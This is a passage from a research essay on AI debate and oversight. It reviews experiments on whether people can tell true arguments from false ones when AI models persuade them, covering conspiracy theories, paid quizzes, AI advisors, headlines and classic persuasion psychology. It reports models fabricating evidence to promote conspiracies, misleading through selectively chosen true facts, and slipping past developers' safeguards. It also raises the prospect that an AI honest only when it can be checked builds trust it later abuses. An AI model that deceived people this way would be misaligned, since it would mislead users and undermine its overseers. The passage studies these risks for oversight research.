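Reasoning ability matters most when the judge faces a single persuader. It lets the car buyer interpret the seller's silence, and it keeps the Bayesian judge from being misled by a test that always points to guilt. An opposing persuader can substitute for much of the judge's reasoning and domain knowledge, but only if that opponent knows the relevant facts and can prove them. In debate, the debaters, not the judge, do most of the difficult thinking.

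Every row includes the ability to check claims, and no theorem here lets greater intelligence substitute for it. Intelligence doesn't help a judge who cannot check whether the certificate is genuine, but a judge of modest ability who can reliably check one small claim could, with the right opponents, settle questions far beyond their own understanding. The theorems assume this reliability, so experiments are needed to test whether people or language models have it.

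## Experiments that pit true claims against false ones with human listeners

Researchers can measure the truth advantage directly by having the same persuader argue for true claims with some people and false claims with others. Most such experiments pair each listener with a single persuader, so they resemble consultancy more than debate. They are informative only if the persuader is skilled, because almost anyone can resist someone who lies badly.

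Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had AI systems and people compete to change opinions about UK policy in typed conversations. The AI systems moved opinions 4.6 percentage points further than elite debaters, including four world champions, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. The debaters chose the topics and averaged eight hours of paid preparation. In another experiment, people could give away part of a £1 bonus. Talking to an AI system raised the average gift to Save the Children by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for a professional canvasser. Policy questions have no agreed right answer, so these contests measure how persuasive the speakers were, not how well the listeners judged.

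### Conspiracy theories, argued both ways

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 American adults. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people who answered between 25 and 75, so that everyone's belief could rise or fall. A language model then argued for the theory with about half of them and against it with the rest, in a typed conversation that usually lasted five to ten minutes. In three of the four experiments, its instructions allowed it to invent evidence for either side. An automated fact-checker rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true, so arguing against a theory nearly always meant arguing for the truth.

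The first experiment had 1,092 participants and used a version of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, that researchers had retrained to stop refusing harmful requests. Belief rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the false theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 1 point in favour of the truth to 4 points in favour of the falsehood, so the result is consistent with at most a very small average advantage for the truth.

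OpenAI's safeguards made little difference. In the second experiment, with 814 people, the standard version of GPT-4o argued for the conspiracy in 97% of the conversations where it was told to. Belief rose by 11.9 points in the group where GPT-4o was told to argue for the conspiracy and fell by 12.9 points in the group where it was told to argue against it, again with no significant difference in the size of the shift. One participant's confidence that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after a conversation full of fabricated evidence.

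Participants also rated the arguments for conspiracies as more informative and stronger than the arguments against them (the strength ratings were 4.11 versus 3.84 out of 5 in the first experiment). Costello and colleagues suggest that a model arguing for a theory affirmed something the participant already half believed, while a model arguing against it had to challenge the participant's judgement.

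Large changes in belief were more common towards the truth than away from it, though the averages don't show this. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory moved at least 40 points towards the truth, while 7% of those who heard the case for it moved that far towards the falsehood. Part of this gap may come from the scale, which ran from 0 to 100. The average starting belief was 55, so more people probably had room to fall 40 points than to rise 40. Still, the pattern appeared again in the fourth experiment, so true arguments may be better than false ones at making people abandon a belief altogether.

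Corrections worked too. After the first experiment, the researchers told everyone who had heard the case for a conspiracy that the AI might have used false information, and a second AI conversation rebutted the false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, ending below where it had started. The participant who had reached 99% went down to 10%. This is encouraging for debate, where an opponent supplies the rebuttal. But the researchers had told these participants that the AI might have misled them, and the correcting model could read the persuader's instructions. A debate judge has to work out which side's accusations to believe.

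### Telling the persuader to be honest

In the third experiment, with 818 people, Costello and colleagues told standard GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Its arguments for a conspiracy now raised belief by only 4.6 points, while its arguments against one still lowered belief by 11.0.

Some of that drop came from the model failing to promote the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was instructed to. In those conversations, it often began laying out accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief fell by 14.4 points. When the model did argue for the theory, its effect was 64% as large as the unconstrained version's.

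This is a real advantage for truth, but it came from restricting the persuader, not from listeners becoming more discerning. A developer who could trust an AI system to obey an instruction to be honest would have much less need for a judge.

True claims could still mislead listeners. Costello and colleagues ranked the conversations promoting conspiracies by the accuracy of the model's claims. In the most accurate quarter, belief in the conspiracy still rose by 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points in the first three experiments. The model had selected suggestive facts and left out context, a practice known as paltering. A judge who checks each claim separately could find them all true and still accept a false conclusion.

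The fourth experiment, with 1,272 people, used four newer models that had their default safeguards and were allowed to invent evidence. Three of the models changed people's views substantially in both directions.

| Model | Rise in belief when arguing for the conspiracy | Fall in belief when arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 points | 17.1 points | 40.7% |
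| Grok 4 | 20.9 points | 18.5 points | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 points | 25.3 points | 88.6% |

The truth did better with Gemini and worse with Claude, which produced the biggest rise in false belief despite making far fewer false claims than the other two. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but these results show no sign that listeners penalised models in proportion to their false claims. The fourth model, GPT-5.2, usually argued against the conspiracy despite the instruction, and belief fell by 14.0 points among the people it was supposed to mislead.

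People were more careful about what they would say in public. Participants in the fourth experiment wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and rated how likely they would be to share it. Hearing the case against a conspiracy cut the share who would post in its favour by 23.9 percentage points. Hearing the case for it raised that share by about 9 points with both Claude and Grok, but neither rise was statistically significant. Costello and colleagues think people may take more care when their reputation is at stake. If they are right, a judge who has to defend a verdict publicly might be harder to mislead than someone giving a rating in private. The experiment did not test verdicts.

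### A quiz with money at stake

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid quiz takers for correct answers, whereas the conspiracy experiments offered no reward for being right. They also paid human persuaders when quiz takers chose the answer they were assigned to defend. Each quiz had ten two-choice questions drawn from trivia, illusions and forecasts. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Of the 888 quiz takers, 354 chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an AI model from 2024, 354 chatted with a person, and 180 worked alone. A follow-up study used DeepSeek v3 and replaced the forecasts with questions on finance and conspiracy theories.

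The last two columns of the table show each change in accuracy as a share of the answers that could have changed. People working alone got 29.8% of the questions in the first study wrong. Claude's truthful arguments reduced that by 12.2 percentage points, or 41% of the errors.

| Persuader | Accuracy alone | Persuader argues for the right answer | Persuader argues for the wrong answer | Errors corrected | Right answers lost |
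|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | 82.4% (+12.2) | 55.1% (−15.1) | 41% | 22% |
| Paid humans | 70.2% | 78.0% (+7.8) | 62.4% (−7.8) | 26% | 11% |
| DeepSeek v3 | 75.3% | 83.6% (+8.3) | 57.8% (−17.5) | 34% | 23% |

Dishonest arguments lowered quiz takers' accuracy at least as much as honest ones raised it. If half of Claude's arguments are honest and half are dishonest, quiz takers average 68.8%, slightly below the 70.2% they would have scored alone. With human persuaders, the gains and losses cancel exactly. With DeepSeek, the same mix lowers accuracy from 75.3% to 70.7%.

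The truth did better when measured by shares, since all three kinds of persuader corrected a larger share of wrong answers than the share of right answers they overturned. Both descriptions are correct because people working alone got far more answers right than wrong, which the authors warn left more room for harm than for help.

In the quiz, Claude's arguments did not improve listeners' ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, and may have slightly reduced it. Quiz takers chose the right answer 82.4% of the time when Claude argued for it, and the wrong answer 44.9% of the time when Claude argued for that, a truth advantage of 37.5 points. People working alone chose right answers 70.2% of the time and wrong ones 29.8%, a gap of 40.4 points. Without this unaided baseline, the 37.5-point advantage could be mistaken for evidence that the arguments helped.

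Quiz takers showed some sign of learning. Claude's success at persuading them of wrong answers fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each question, while its success with right answers did not fall significantly. DeepSeek showed a similar pattern. Quiz takers who had confidently resisted one of Claude's false arguments followed its later advice less often, 60.5% of the time compared with 72.6%. Human persuaders did not lose influence as the quiz went on, whether they argued for right or wrong answers.

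### Unsure listeners and confident ones

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) looked at what listeners believed beforehand. Participants answered 30 two-option questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five with an advisor, for up to five minutes each, before answering again. On the first four, the advisor was always right, always wrong or, in some experiments, right half the time. On the fifth, the advisor always disagreed with the participant.

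The first two experiments had 123 and 128 students and used OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the advisor. The fifth question was one each participant had been very unsure about, with average confidence just above 20%. The researchers found no truth advantage on this question. In the first experiment, the advisor persuaded participants 76% of the time when it was right and 82% when it was wrong, a difference small enough to be chance.

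Participants had answered the first question with great confidence, and the advisor did not yet have a track record. In the two experiments combined, when the advisor disagreed, it changed people's minds 84% of the time if it was right and 57% if it was wrong. The researchers had not planned this comparison, but they did plan a test with confident participants in the fourth experiment, which used 263 adults as listeners and compared OpenAI's GPT-5 with human advisors.

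| Setting, where advisor and listener disagreed | Success when right | Success when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI advisor, unsure listeners (experiment 1, fifth question) | 76% | 82% |
| AI advisor, confident listeners (experiments 1 and 2, first question) | 84% | 57% |
| AI advisor, confident listeners (experiment 4, fifth question) | 78% | 63% |
| Human advisor, confident listeners (experiment 4, fifth question) | 65% | 33% |

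In the fourth experiment, the truth advantage was statistically significant for human advisors but fell just short of significance for the AI (p = .060). The difference between the two kinds of advisor was not significant, so the experiment does not show that AI persuaders erased the advantage. Some of the truth advantage among human advisors probably came from people being poor liars. When they had to argue against their own answer, they succeeded 74% of the time with true claims and 26% with false ones. When they argued for their own answer, the figures were 56% and 43%. This result fits Irving and Askell's warning about volunteers who are bad at lying.

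Jones and colleagues then combined the AI conversations in which the advisor's track record could not distort the comparison. They estimated a truth advantage of about 1 percentage point for listeners who were 50% confident and about 17 points for those who were 90% confident. The advantage grew mainly because confident listeners who had started out right were harder to persuade. Their estimated chance of giving in to the advisor fell from 82% at 50% confidence to 60% at 90% confidence. For listeners who had started out wrong, it fell only from 83% to 77%.

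That is close to what an overseer would want, since people who were confidently wrong stayed open to correction. But listeners can't tell which group they are in. When participants said they were at least 90% sure of an answer, they were wrong 45% of the time. Being right also gave little protection. In the third experiment, the advisor used conversation to talk 42% of participants out of the correct answer they were most sure of, in which their average confidence was 95%.

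The third experiment, with 420 students, also replaced some conversations with a message that named an answer and gave no reasons. Among people who received no feedback, confident listeners accepted 81% of true claims and 48% of false ones in conversation, but 25% and 32% when they saw only the message. So the advantage of true claims seems to come from something in the discussion rather than from the plausibility of the answers. The comparison is confounded, though, because each advisor was either right on all of these questions or wrong on all of them. The gap was also not detectable on the first question (65% against 59%).

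An AI advisor may also argue better for answers it would have given anyway. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 used mathematics and scientific principles more often when defending true answers, and GPT-4.5 occasionally conceded when defending false ones. Jones and colleagues found concessions in 8% of the AI conversations about false answers and in only one of 1,467 about true answers. When conversations with concessions are excluded, the combined truth advantage falls just short of statistical significance, although it still grows with confidence. GPT-5 never conceded in 702 conversations, so any part of the truth advantage that depends on the persuader conceding may not appear with newer models.

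### Learning whom to trust

In the first experiment, participants learned the correct answer after each conversation. On the fifth question, an advisor that had been right all four previous times succeeded 95% of the time, and one that had been wrong all four times succeeded 61% of the time. In the second experiment, participants received no feedback, and the success rates were 90% and 89%.

The third experiment assigned feedback at random and found the same pattern. On the last question, where the advisor was always wrong, an advisor with a perfect record until then misled 67% of people who had received feedback and 38% of those who had not, because feedback had taught the first group to trust it. An AI system that is honest whenever someone can check its answers might earn the same trust and then mislead people on a question nobody can check.

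Feedback mostly changed how much people trusted the source. Listeners who learn to distrust an advisor will reject its lies but may also reject its good advice, just as the stricter hypothetical judge accepts fewer claims of every kind. Participants in the first experiment received feedback on the first four questions, but their accuracy on the fifth still fell from 51% before the conversation to 47% afterwards.

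Two traits that might make someone a better judge had different effects. Participants who scored higher on need for cognition, a questionnaire measure of how much people enjoy effortful thinking, were harder to persuade, by about 4 percentage points per standard deviation. Those who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability gave more accurate initial answers but were no harder to persuade. The analysis of need for cognition combined resistance to true and false arguments, so it does not establish that true arguments have a larger advantage with people who enjoy thinking hard. Costello and colleagues similarly found that more educated participants were slightly harder to persuade, but their measure combined shifts towards belief in conspiracies with shifts away from it.

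### Accuracy falls as persuasion rises

A political opinion may have no right answer, but the facts offered to support it can be true or false. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults, and checked the facts the models offered. They varied the model, its training and its instructions.

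GPT-4o picked out 466,769 checkable claims from the models' messages. A version of GPT-4o with web search then scored each claim from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate). To test the method, two professional fact-checkers also scored 198 messages. Their ratings correlated with the machine's at 0.84 for accuracy and 0.87 for the number of claims. Those messages came from one version of GPT-4o, so the test provides less evidence that the method works for other models' claims.

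The average accuracy score was 77, and 81% of claims scored above 50, the cut-off for accuracy. But the changes that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions 3.5 points further than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was about 12.5 points lower. Telling a model to argue with facts and evidence was the most persuasive of eight strategies. Under that instruction, 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

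The researchers also trained a second model to predict which of several possible replies would be most persuasive, and used it to choose replies for open-source models. Persuasion rose by 2.3 points and the share of accurate claims fell by 2.2 points. Fine-tuning the same models on successful conversations raised accuracy by 4.9 points and had no significant effect on persuasion, so persuasion and accuracy don't always move in opposite directions.

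Inaccuracy looks more like a side effect of persuasion than a cause of it. When Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues told one model to fabricate information, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive. Across all conditions, false claims did not add to persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. That is slightly reassuring, because a persuader gains nothing from a lie as such, but false claims did not reduce persuasion either.

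### Why false arguments do so well

The number of apparent facts explains much of the persuasion. In the 2025 political experiments, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. In the 2026 contest with human experts, AI systems made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI system to human message length and writing speed, it made about 12 and lost its entire advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

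The number of claims cannot be the whole explanation, however. When Costello and colleagues restricted GPT-4o to accurate claims, it made almost as many substantive claims per conversation (12.0, down from 12.6, averaged over both sides) but became much less effective at promoting conspiracies. Political issues may differ from conspiracy theories in this respect. Both sides of a housing policy debate can find plenty of facts to support them, whereas someone defending a false conspiracy theory runs short and has to invent facts or use real ones misleadingly.

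Weak prior knowledge explains the evidence better than any other single factor, and it helps reconcile the experiments. Costello and colleagues deliberately chose people who were unsure, and the results from Jones and colleagues suggest that such people have almost no truth advantage. The quiz also supports this explanation, since people who would have been right were harder to sway than people who would have been wrong. But confidence is an imperfect measure of knowledge, and self-rated expertise did not protect anyone. The confident and correct listeners may have had a specific reason for their answer that they could compare with the advisor's argument, but nobody measured whether they did.

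Another explanation, from Costello and colleagues, is that people cannot check facts in the middle of a conversation. Some evidence supports this. In the 2026 contest, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether listeners felt that their partner had lied or made things up. But none of these experiments compared listeners who were allowed to look things up with listeners who were not. The quiz prohibited web searches, and Jones and colleagues excluded anyone who admitted to using outside sources. The results therefore apply to people who could not check claims, and we don't know how much a search engine would have helped them.

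### From the laboratory to a working judge

The choice of topics may have led these experiments to understate the advantage of true claims. Jones and colleagues picked questions that people tend to get wrong (average accuracy was 47% in a trial run), so the true answers were often counterintuitive. In the conspiracy experiments, the truth was nearly always the official account, and participants had already heard enough against it to doubt it. False arguments might do worse on everyday questions where the truth is also more intuitive.

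Most of the results also come from answers people gave moments after a short chat. Opinions reported on a slider are easy to change, and many of the changes fade. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that about 40% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after one month. In the 2026 contest, the AI systems' effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months, and their effect on donations was no longer detectable after four and a half months. These follow-ups did not compare true claims with false ones, so it is unknown whether false beliefs fade faster.

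There is little evidence that AI persuasion is equally strong outside experiments. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues doubt that people would sit through long, fact-heavy political conversations unless they were paid. This is a good reason to be cautious about predicting effects on elections. It is less reassuring for AI oversight, where judges read the arguments as part of their job and their verdicts take effect immediately, even if they would change their minds a month later.

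## Whether reasoning ability and lie detection protect ordinary people

Some listeners in those experiments must have reasoned better than others, and if competence protects a judge, the truth advantage should be larger for the better reasoners. Jones and colleagues found that people who enjoy effortful thinking are harder to persuade, but this does not settle the question. Psychologists studied it long before language models existed, using adverts, tables of data, news headlines and puzzles.

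### Careful listeners and "strong" arguments

The psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed the elaboration likelihood model in the early 1980s to explain when the quality of an argument matters. According to the model, people weigh a message's arguments when they are motivated and able to think about it (the "central route"), and otherwise rely on shortcuts (the "peripheral route"). Petty's slides, published by the National Cancer Institute (2020), include shortcuts such as accepting the first plausible piece of evidence or being swayed by an attractive speaker. The two routes are the ends of a continuum, and most listeners are somewhere in between.

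In *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann (1983) showed students a magazine advert for a fictional razor. Some students expected to choose a razor for themselves soon afterwards, so they had a reason to pay attention. The advert made either strong or weak arguments and featured either sports celebrities or ordinary people. Argument quality made more difference to students who expected to choose a razor, and the celebrities made more difference to the others.

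An earlier experiment, in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman, 1981), had a similar result. Students heard a proposal that they should have to pass a comprehensive exam to graduate. Those who thought the exam might start the next year responded mainly to the arguments, while those who thought it was ten years away responded mainly to whether the source was a high school class or a commission led by a Princeton professor.

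The ability to concentrate also matters. In *Distraction Can Enhance or Reduce Yielding to Propaganda*, Petty, Wells and Brock (1976) found that distracting listeners made strong arguments less persuasive and weak arguments more persuasive.

The experimenters did not choose the strong arguments for being true, and the claims about the razor could not have been true because the razor did not exist. Petty and Cacioppo tried out arguments on other people and called a message strong if it produced mostly favourable thoughts. The finding that attentive listeners are moved more by strong arguments and less by weak ones is therefore less useful to an overseer than it looks. A First Look, a website that accompanies a communication textbook, notes that Petty and Cacioppo had no absolute standard for telling sound arguments from specious ones.

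These experiments show that careful listeners respond more to arguments that hold up when people think about them. True arguments may hold up better on average, but a false one that held up after a few minutes' thought would also count as strong, and the model predicts that it would persuade a careful listener more than a careless one.

Careful thought can also be biased. Petty and Cacioppo allowed for listeners who begin with a conclusion and interpret the evidence to fit it.

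### Numerate partisans

The best-known evidence that good reasoners do this comes from *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, in which Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) showed 1,111 American adults a table of invented results. In one version, 223 people who used a new skin cream got better and 75 got worse, while 107 people who did not use it got better and 21 got worse. The cream's users did worse than the others, since 75% of them got better, compared with 84% of those who did not use it. Many people conclude that the cream works because 223 is by far the largest number in the table.

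Other participants saw the same numbers presented as changes in crime in cities with and without a ban on concealed handguns. The researchers swapped the column headings at random, so the correct answer favoured gun control for some people and counted against it for others. Across all versions, 59% of participants got the answer wrong.

Participants also took a nine-question test of numeracy, the ability and inclination to reason with numbers. Among the top tenth of scorers, 75% were correct in the skin cream versions but only 57% in the gun versions. Politics made no meaningful difference in the skin cream versions, but in the gun versions high numeracy helped mainly when the correct answer suited the participant's politics.

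Kahan and colleagues compared partisans whose side the data supported with partisans whose side the data undermined. Among people who answered three numeracy questions correctly, the first group was 25 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly. Among those who answered seven correctly, the gap was 45 points, an increase of 20 points with a wide margin of error (plus or minus 16).

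Kahan and colleagues argue that this happens because working out the percentages takes effort, and numerate people make that effort only when the obvious answer threatens their side. If the effect were general, more capable judges would be more biased on any question where they had a side, which would be bad for oversight.

But the effect has mostly failed to replicate. Ballarini and Sloman (2017), in *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*, found that politics biased people's answers, but did not find more bias in more numerate people. Kahan objected, in emails published in the blog post *Failure of failure to replicate* (2018), that their study differed from the original in sample size and in the range of numeracy and political views it covered. His complaint was reasonable, since it takes a large sample to detect a difference in bias between more and less numerate people.

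A later study, *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023), addressed the objection directly. It tested a representative sample of 2,355 Americans, about twice as many as in the original study. One of the original authors had agreed beforehand that the sample would be suitable. The study used the original numbers and five political topics, including gun control. People were 9.3 points more likely to read the table correctly when the answer suited their politics. But numeracy improved accuracy by almost the same amount whether or not the answer was welcome (coefficients of 0.111 and 0.110). For gun control, the partisan gap was smaller among more numerate people, although that difference could have been due to chance.

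Stagnaro and colleagues also counted earlier attempts by other teams and found one success (in Australia), six failures and three mixed results. One of the failures was Connor, Sullivan and colleagues' *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning in a Western European Sample*, which found no greater polarisation among highly numerate people. Overall, numeracy seems to make people more accurate without removing their political bias.

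Changing how the evidence is presented may reduce the bias more. In *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025) gave participants a similar table about whether allowing Muslim prayer rooms increased support for extremism, and had them answer once without help and once with it. A written explanation of the calculation reduced the bias only slightly, but adding percentages to the table reduced it substantially. The percentages made the right answer easier to see without making anyone a better reasoner, which is closer to improving a judge's ability to check claims.

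### Reflective people and false headlines

Pennycook and Rand (2018), in *Lazy, not biased*, tested Kahan's theory using false news. They measured how reflective people were with the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have tempting wrong answers. For example, if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, how much does the ball cost? Most people say 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents.

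Pennycook and Rand found that more reflective people were better at telling real headlines from false ones. In their first study, about 800 Americans rated the accuracy of 15 real and 15 false headlines, and the correlation between reflectiveness and this ability was .27. In the second, 2,644 people rated 12 of each, and the correlation was .22. It also held for headlines that suited the reader's politics. In the first study, it was .28 for Clinton supporters reading pro-Democrat headlines and .20 for Trump supporters reading pro-Republican ones. If clever people use their reasoning to defend their side, the most reflective partisans should have been the most likely to believe false headlines that favored it, but the studies found no sign of this.

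Reflection accounted for only about 5 to 7% of the variation in how well people told real news from false.

The finding has held up much better than Kahan's. Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2024), in *Susceptibility to online misinformation*, pooled 256,337 judgements by 11,561 people in 31 American experiments. On average, people judged 68.5% of true headlines and 32.8% of false ones to be true, a gap of about 36 percentage points. They also measured people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones separately from their general readiness to call a headline true.

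| Factor | Ability to tell true from false | Readiness to call a headline true |
|---|---|---|
| More analytic thinking | Better (+0.66) | Lower (−0.19) |
| Older age | Better (+0.38) | Lower (−0.19) |
| More education | No clear effect (+0.07) | Higher (+0.10) |
| Headline suits the reader's politics | No clear effect (+0.10) | Higher (+0.29) |
| Headline seems familiar | No clear effect (+0.16) | Much higher (+1.03) |

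The familiarity result comes from only six of the studies. Surprisingly, more educated people were slightly more willing to believe headlines of every kind but not clearly better at telling which were true. Qualifications are therefore a poor way to choose human judges for this skill.

Sultan and colleagues also found a weaker version of Kahan's effect. Politics influenced more analytic people's readiness to believe a headline slightly more than it influenced other people's (0.16), but this did not make them worse at telling true from false. Sultan and colleagues advise caution because the effect is small. *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias* summarises an earlier analysis by Batailler and colleagues, which found no such effect.

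The two lines of research conflict less than their titles suggest. Kahan's participants had to interpret invented data, so they could not get the answer from what they knew about guns. Pennycook and Rand's participants had no data and had to compare each headline with what they already knew. In both settings, better reasoners were more accurate overall.

Neither setting included anyone arguing for the false answer. This matters because reflective people seem to spot false headlines by judging how plausible they are. When Pennycook and Rand analysed the headlines one at a time, reflective people were more likely than others to reject the implausible ones and to accept the plausible ones. This strategy can work well against claims invented to go viral, but it would work less well against a persuader who can make a false claim plausible.

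### Adding an explanation to the falsehood

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, added a simple persuader to the headline test. They had 589 Americans rate headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), see an AI system's verdict, and then revise their rating if they wished. Some participants saw only a true-or-false verdict, while others also saw an explanation by GPT-3, a much older OpenAI model. The verdict was honest for some headlines and deceptive for others.

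A deceptive verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding an explanation raised belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by a further 0.72.

Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations changed ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. They had not planned this comparison, and it may exaggerate the power of deception. If people can already tell true headlines from false ones fairly well, an honest explanation will usually push a rating in the direction it already leans, where it has less room to move. MIT Media Lab's project page, *Deceptive Reasoning by AI Can Amplify Beliefs in Misinformation*, lists another paper with a weaker claim in its title, that deceptive systems with explanations are "just as convincing" as honest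 ones.

Reflective people were not measurably harder to deceive. Both estimates for true headlines (with and without an explanation) leaned towards protection, those for false headlines split one each way, and none of the four was statistically significant. The analysis was exploratory and based on only three test questions, so it is weak evidence that reflection gives no protection. Notably, though, reflection had no detectable benefit once an AI system offered its own verdict, even though it reliably helps people judge headlines shown alone.

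Self-rated knowledge did not protect participants either. Those who said they knew more about a topic used honest verdicts well, but when the explanation was deceptive, they believed false headlines slightly more than other people did (0.18 points per standard deviation). Danry and colleagues suggest overconfidence as one reason. An objective test of knowledge might have given a different result. Self-rated expertise also gave no protection in Jones and colleagues' 2026 experiments, which used much stronger models.

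People did notice bad logic, at least when the headline was false. Some of the deceptive explanations were logically invalid, meaning the verdict would not follow even if the explanation were true. False headlines were rated 0.35 points lower with these explanations than with valid ones. For true headlines, the difference was not significant.

This suggests that a judge who reasons well can see when a conclusion does not follow from the reasons given, but cannot tell by reasoning alone whether an unfamiliar fact is true. A persuader can mislead such a judge by inventing a fact and arguing from it correctly. To catch the invention, the judge needs to know the subject, see the evidence or have a way to check the claim.

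### Spotting a liar

A judge could ignore the argument and try to tell whether the speaker is lying. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined studies in which a total of about 24,000 people judged whether someone was lying, without special equipment or training. They were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They correctly identified 61% of true statements but only 47% of lies, so they believed true statements just 8 percentage points more often than lies.

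Even with an average like that, a few people could be excellent lie detectors, and a developer might want to hire them as judges. Bond and DePaulo looked for such people in *Individual Differences in Judging Deception* (2008), an analysis of 247 samples. Many of the people who score well on a small test are just lucky. If 200 people each judge 20 statements, with a 54% chance of being right each time, about nine will score 75% or higher. After correcting for luck, Bond and DePaulo found that the standard deviation in people's ability to detect lies was less than one percentage point. The best judges did no better than chance would predict. People differed much more in how readily they believed others, and the outcome depended more on how credible the speaker seemed than on anything about the judge.

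We can learn little from these results about how well people judge arguments. In a typical study, the judge watches a stranger speak briefly about something the judge knows nothing about, such as the stranger's opinion of a friend. The judge usually has nothing to check and has to rely on the speaker's manner, but liars don't behave very differently from honest people. An argument gives the judge more to check, because its steps may not follow, its claims may contradict each other, or it may conflict with something the judge already knows.

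Outside the laboratory, people also tend to catch lies by finding evidence. Park, Levine and colleagues (2002), in *How People Really Detect Lies*, asked about 200 students to recall a lie they had discovered. Most had found out from other people, physical evidence or a confession, and very few from the liar's behaviour alone.

Lie detection skills would be of little use with an AI system, because written text has no face or voice and a model can defend a false answer as fluently as a true one. Any advantage true answers have over false ones has to come from the content of the argument or from what the judge can find out elsewhere.

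### Puzzles on which truth wins

The best evidence that an argument's content can be enough for people to recognize the right answer comes from groups solving puzzles. The psychologist Patrick Laughlin spent decades studying how groups reach an answer when their members disagree. On mathematical problems, one member with the correct answer is often enough to persuade the whole group, a pattern psychologists call "truth wins", even when everyone else starts out wrong.

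Working in groups can greatly improve reasoning. In *Collaborative Reasoning*, Moshman and Geil (1998) gave students a logic puzzle that asked which cards to turn over to test a rule. Of the students working alone, 9% solved it, compared with 75% of groups.

Groups might follow whoever sounds most confident, who may also tend to be right. Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014) tested this in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*. In one puzzle from this area of research, Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person?

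Most people say there is no way to tell, because they don't know whether Linda is married. But the answer is yes either way. If she is married, she is looking at Patrick, who is unmarried. If she is unmarried, Paul, who is married, is looking at her.

In their first two experiments, Trouche and colleagues gave people working alone a written argument against their own answer, with no sign of how confident its author was. Many who had been wrong switched to the right answer, while hardly anyone who had been right switched to a wrong one. The most confident people were as likely to change their minds as the least confident. Two further experiments, one with adults and one with ten-year-olds, had participants work alone, then in groups, then alone again on new problems. The member with the right answer nearly always convinced the group, even when someone else was more confident. Many participants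 then solved the new problems, so they had understood the argument rather than just deferred to the person making it.

Here the truth has a large advantage among ordinary people, including children, and that advantage comes from the arguments themselves. This is the clearest case of persuasiveness tracking truth in the research on human listeners.

### Mercier's case against gullibility

Hugo Mercier, who co-wrote that study, argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people in general are much harder to fool than is commonly believed. He reasons that communication could not have lasted in human evolution if it had routinely harmed listeners, so people must have evolved ways of filtering what they hear. They compare a claim with what they already believe, weigh any reasons the speaker gives, and consider whether the speaker is well informed and well-intentioned towards them. Mercier calls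 this "open vigilance", because it lets people accept surprising claims when the reasons are good enough.

Mercier cites the poor record of mass persuasion as evidence. Propaganda, political campaigns and advertising mostly fail to change minds, and work best when they tell people what they were already inclined to believe. Mercier argues that when people cannot evaluate a message, they usually fall back on their existing views. On this account, people are more likely to go wrong by rejecting something true than by accepting something false.

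Much of this evidence is only about resistance to persuasion, and a public that ignores most propaganda may also ignore most public health advice. The puzzle experiments support Mercier more strongly, because they show people accepting good arguments and rejecting bad ones on the same question. The AI persuasion experiments count against a general claim that people are hard to persuade, since a few minutes of conversation changed many people's minds in both directions. Mercier's account can explain some of this, because the listeners heard many specific reasons, which they could not check, from a source that seemed well informed. But if vigilance fails under those conditions, it will not protect an overseer who has to work under them.

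### Answers that nobody can demonstrate

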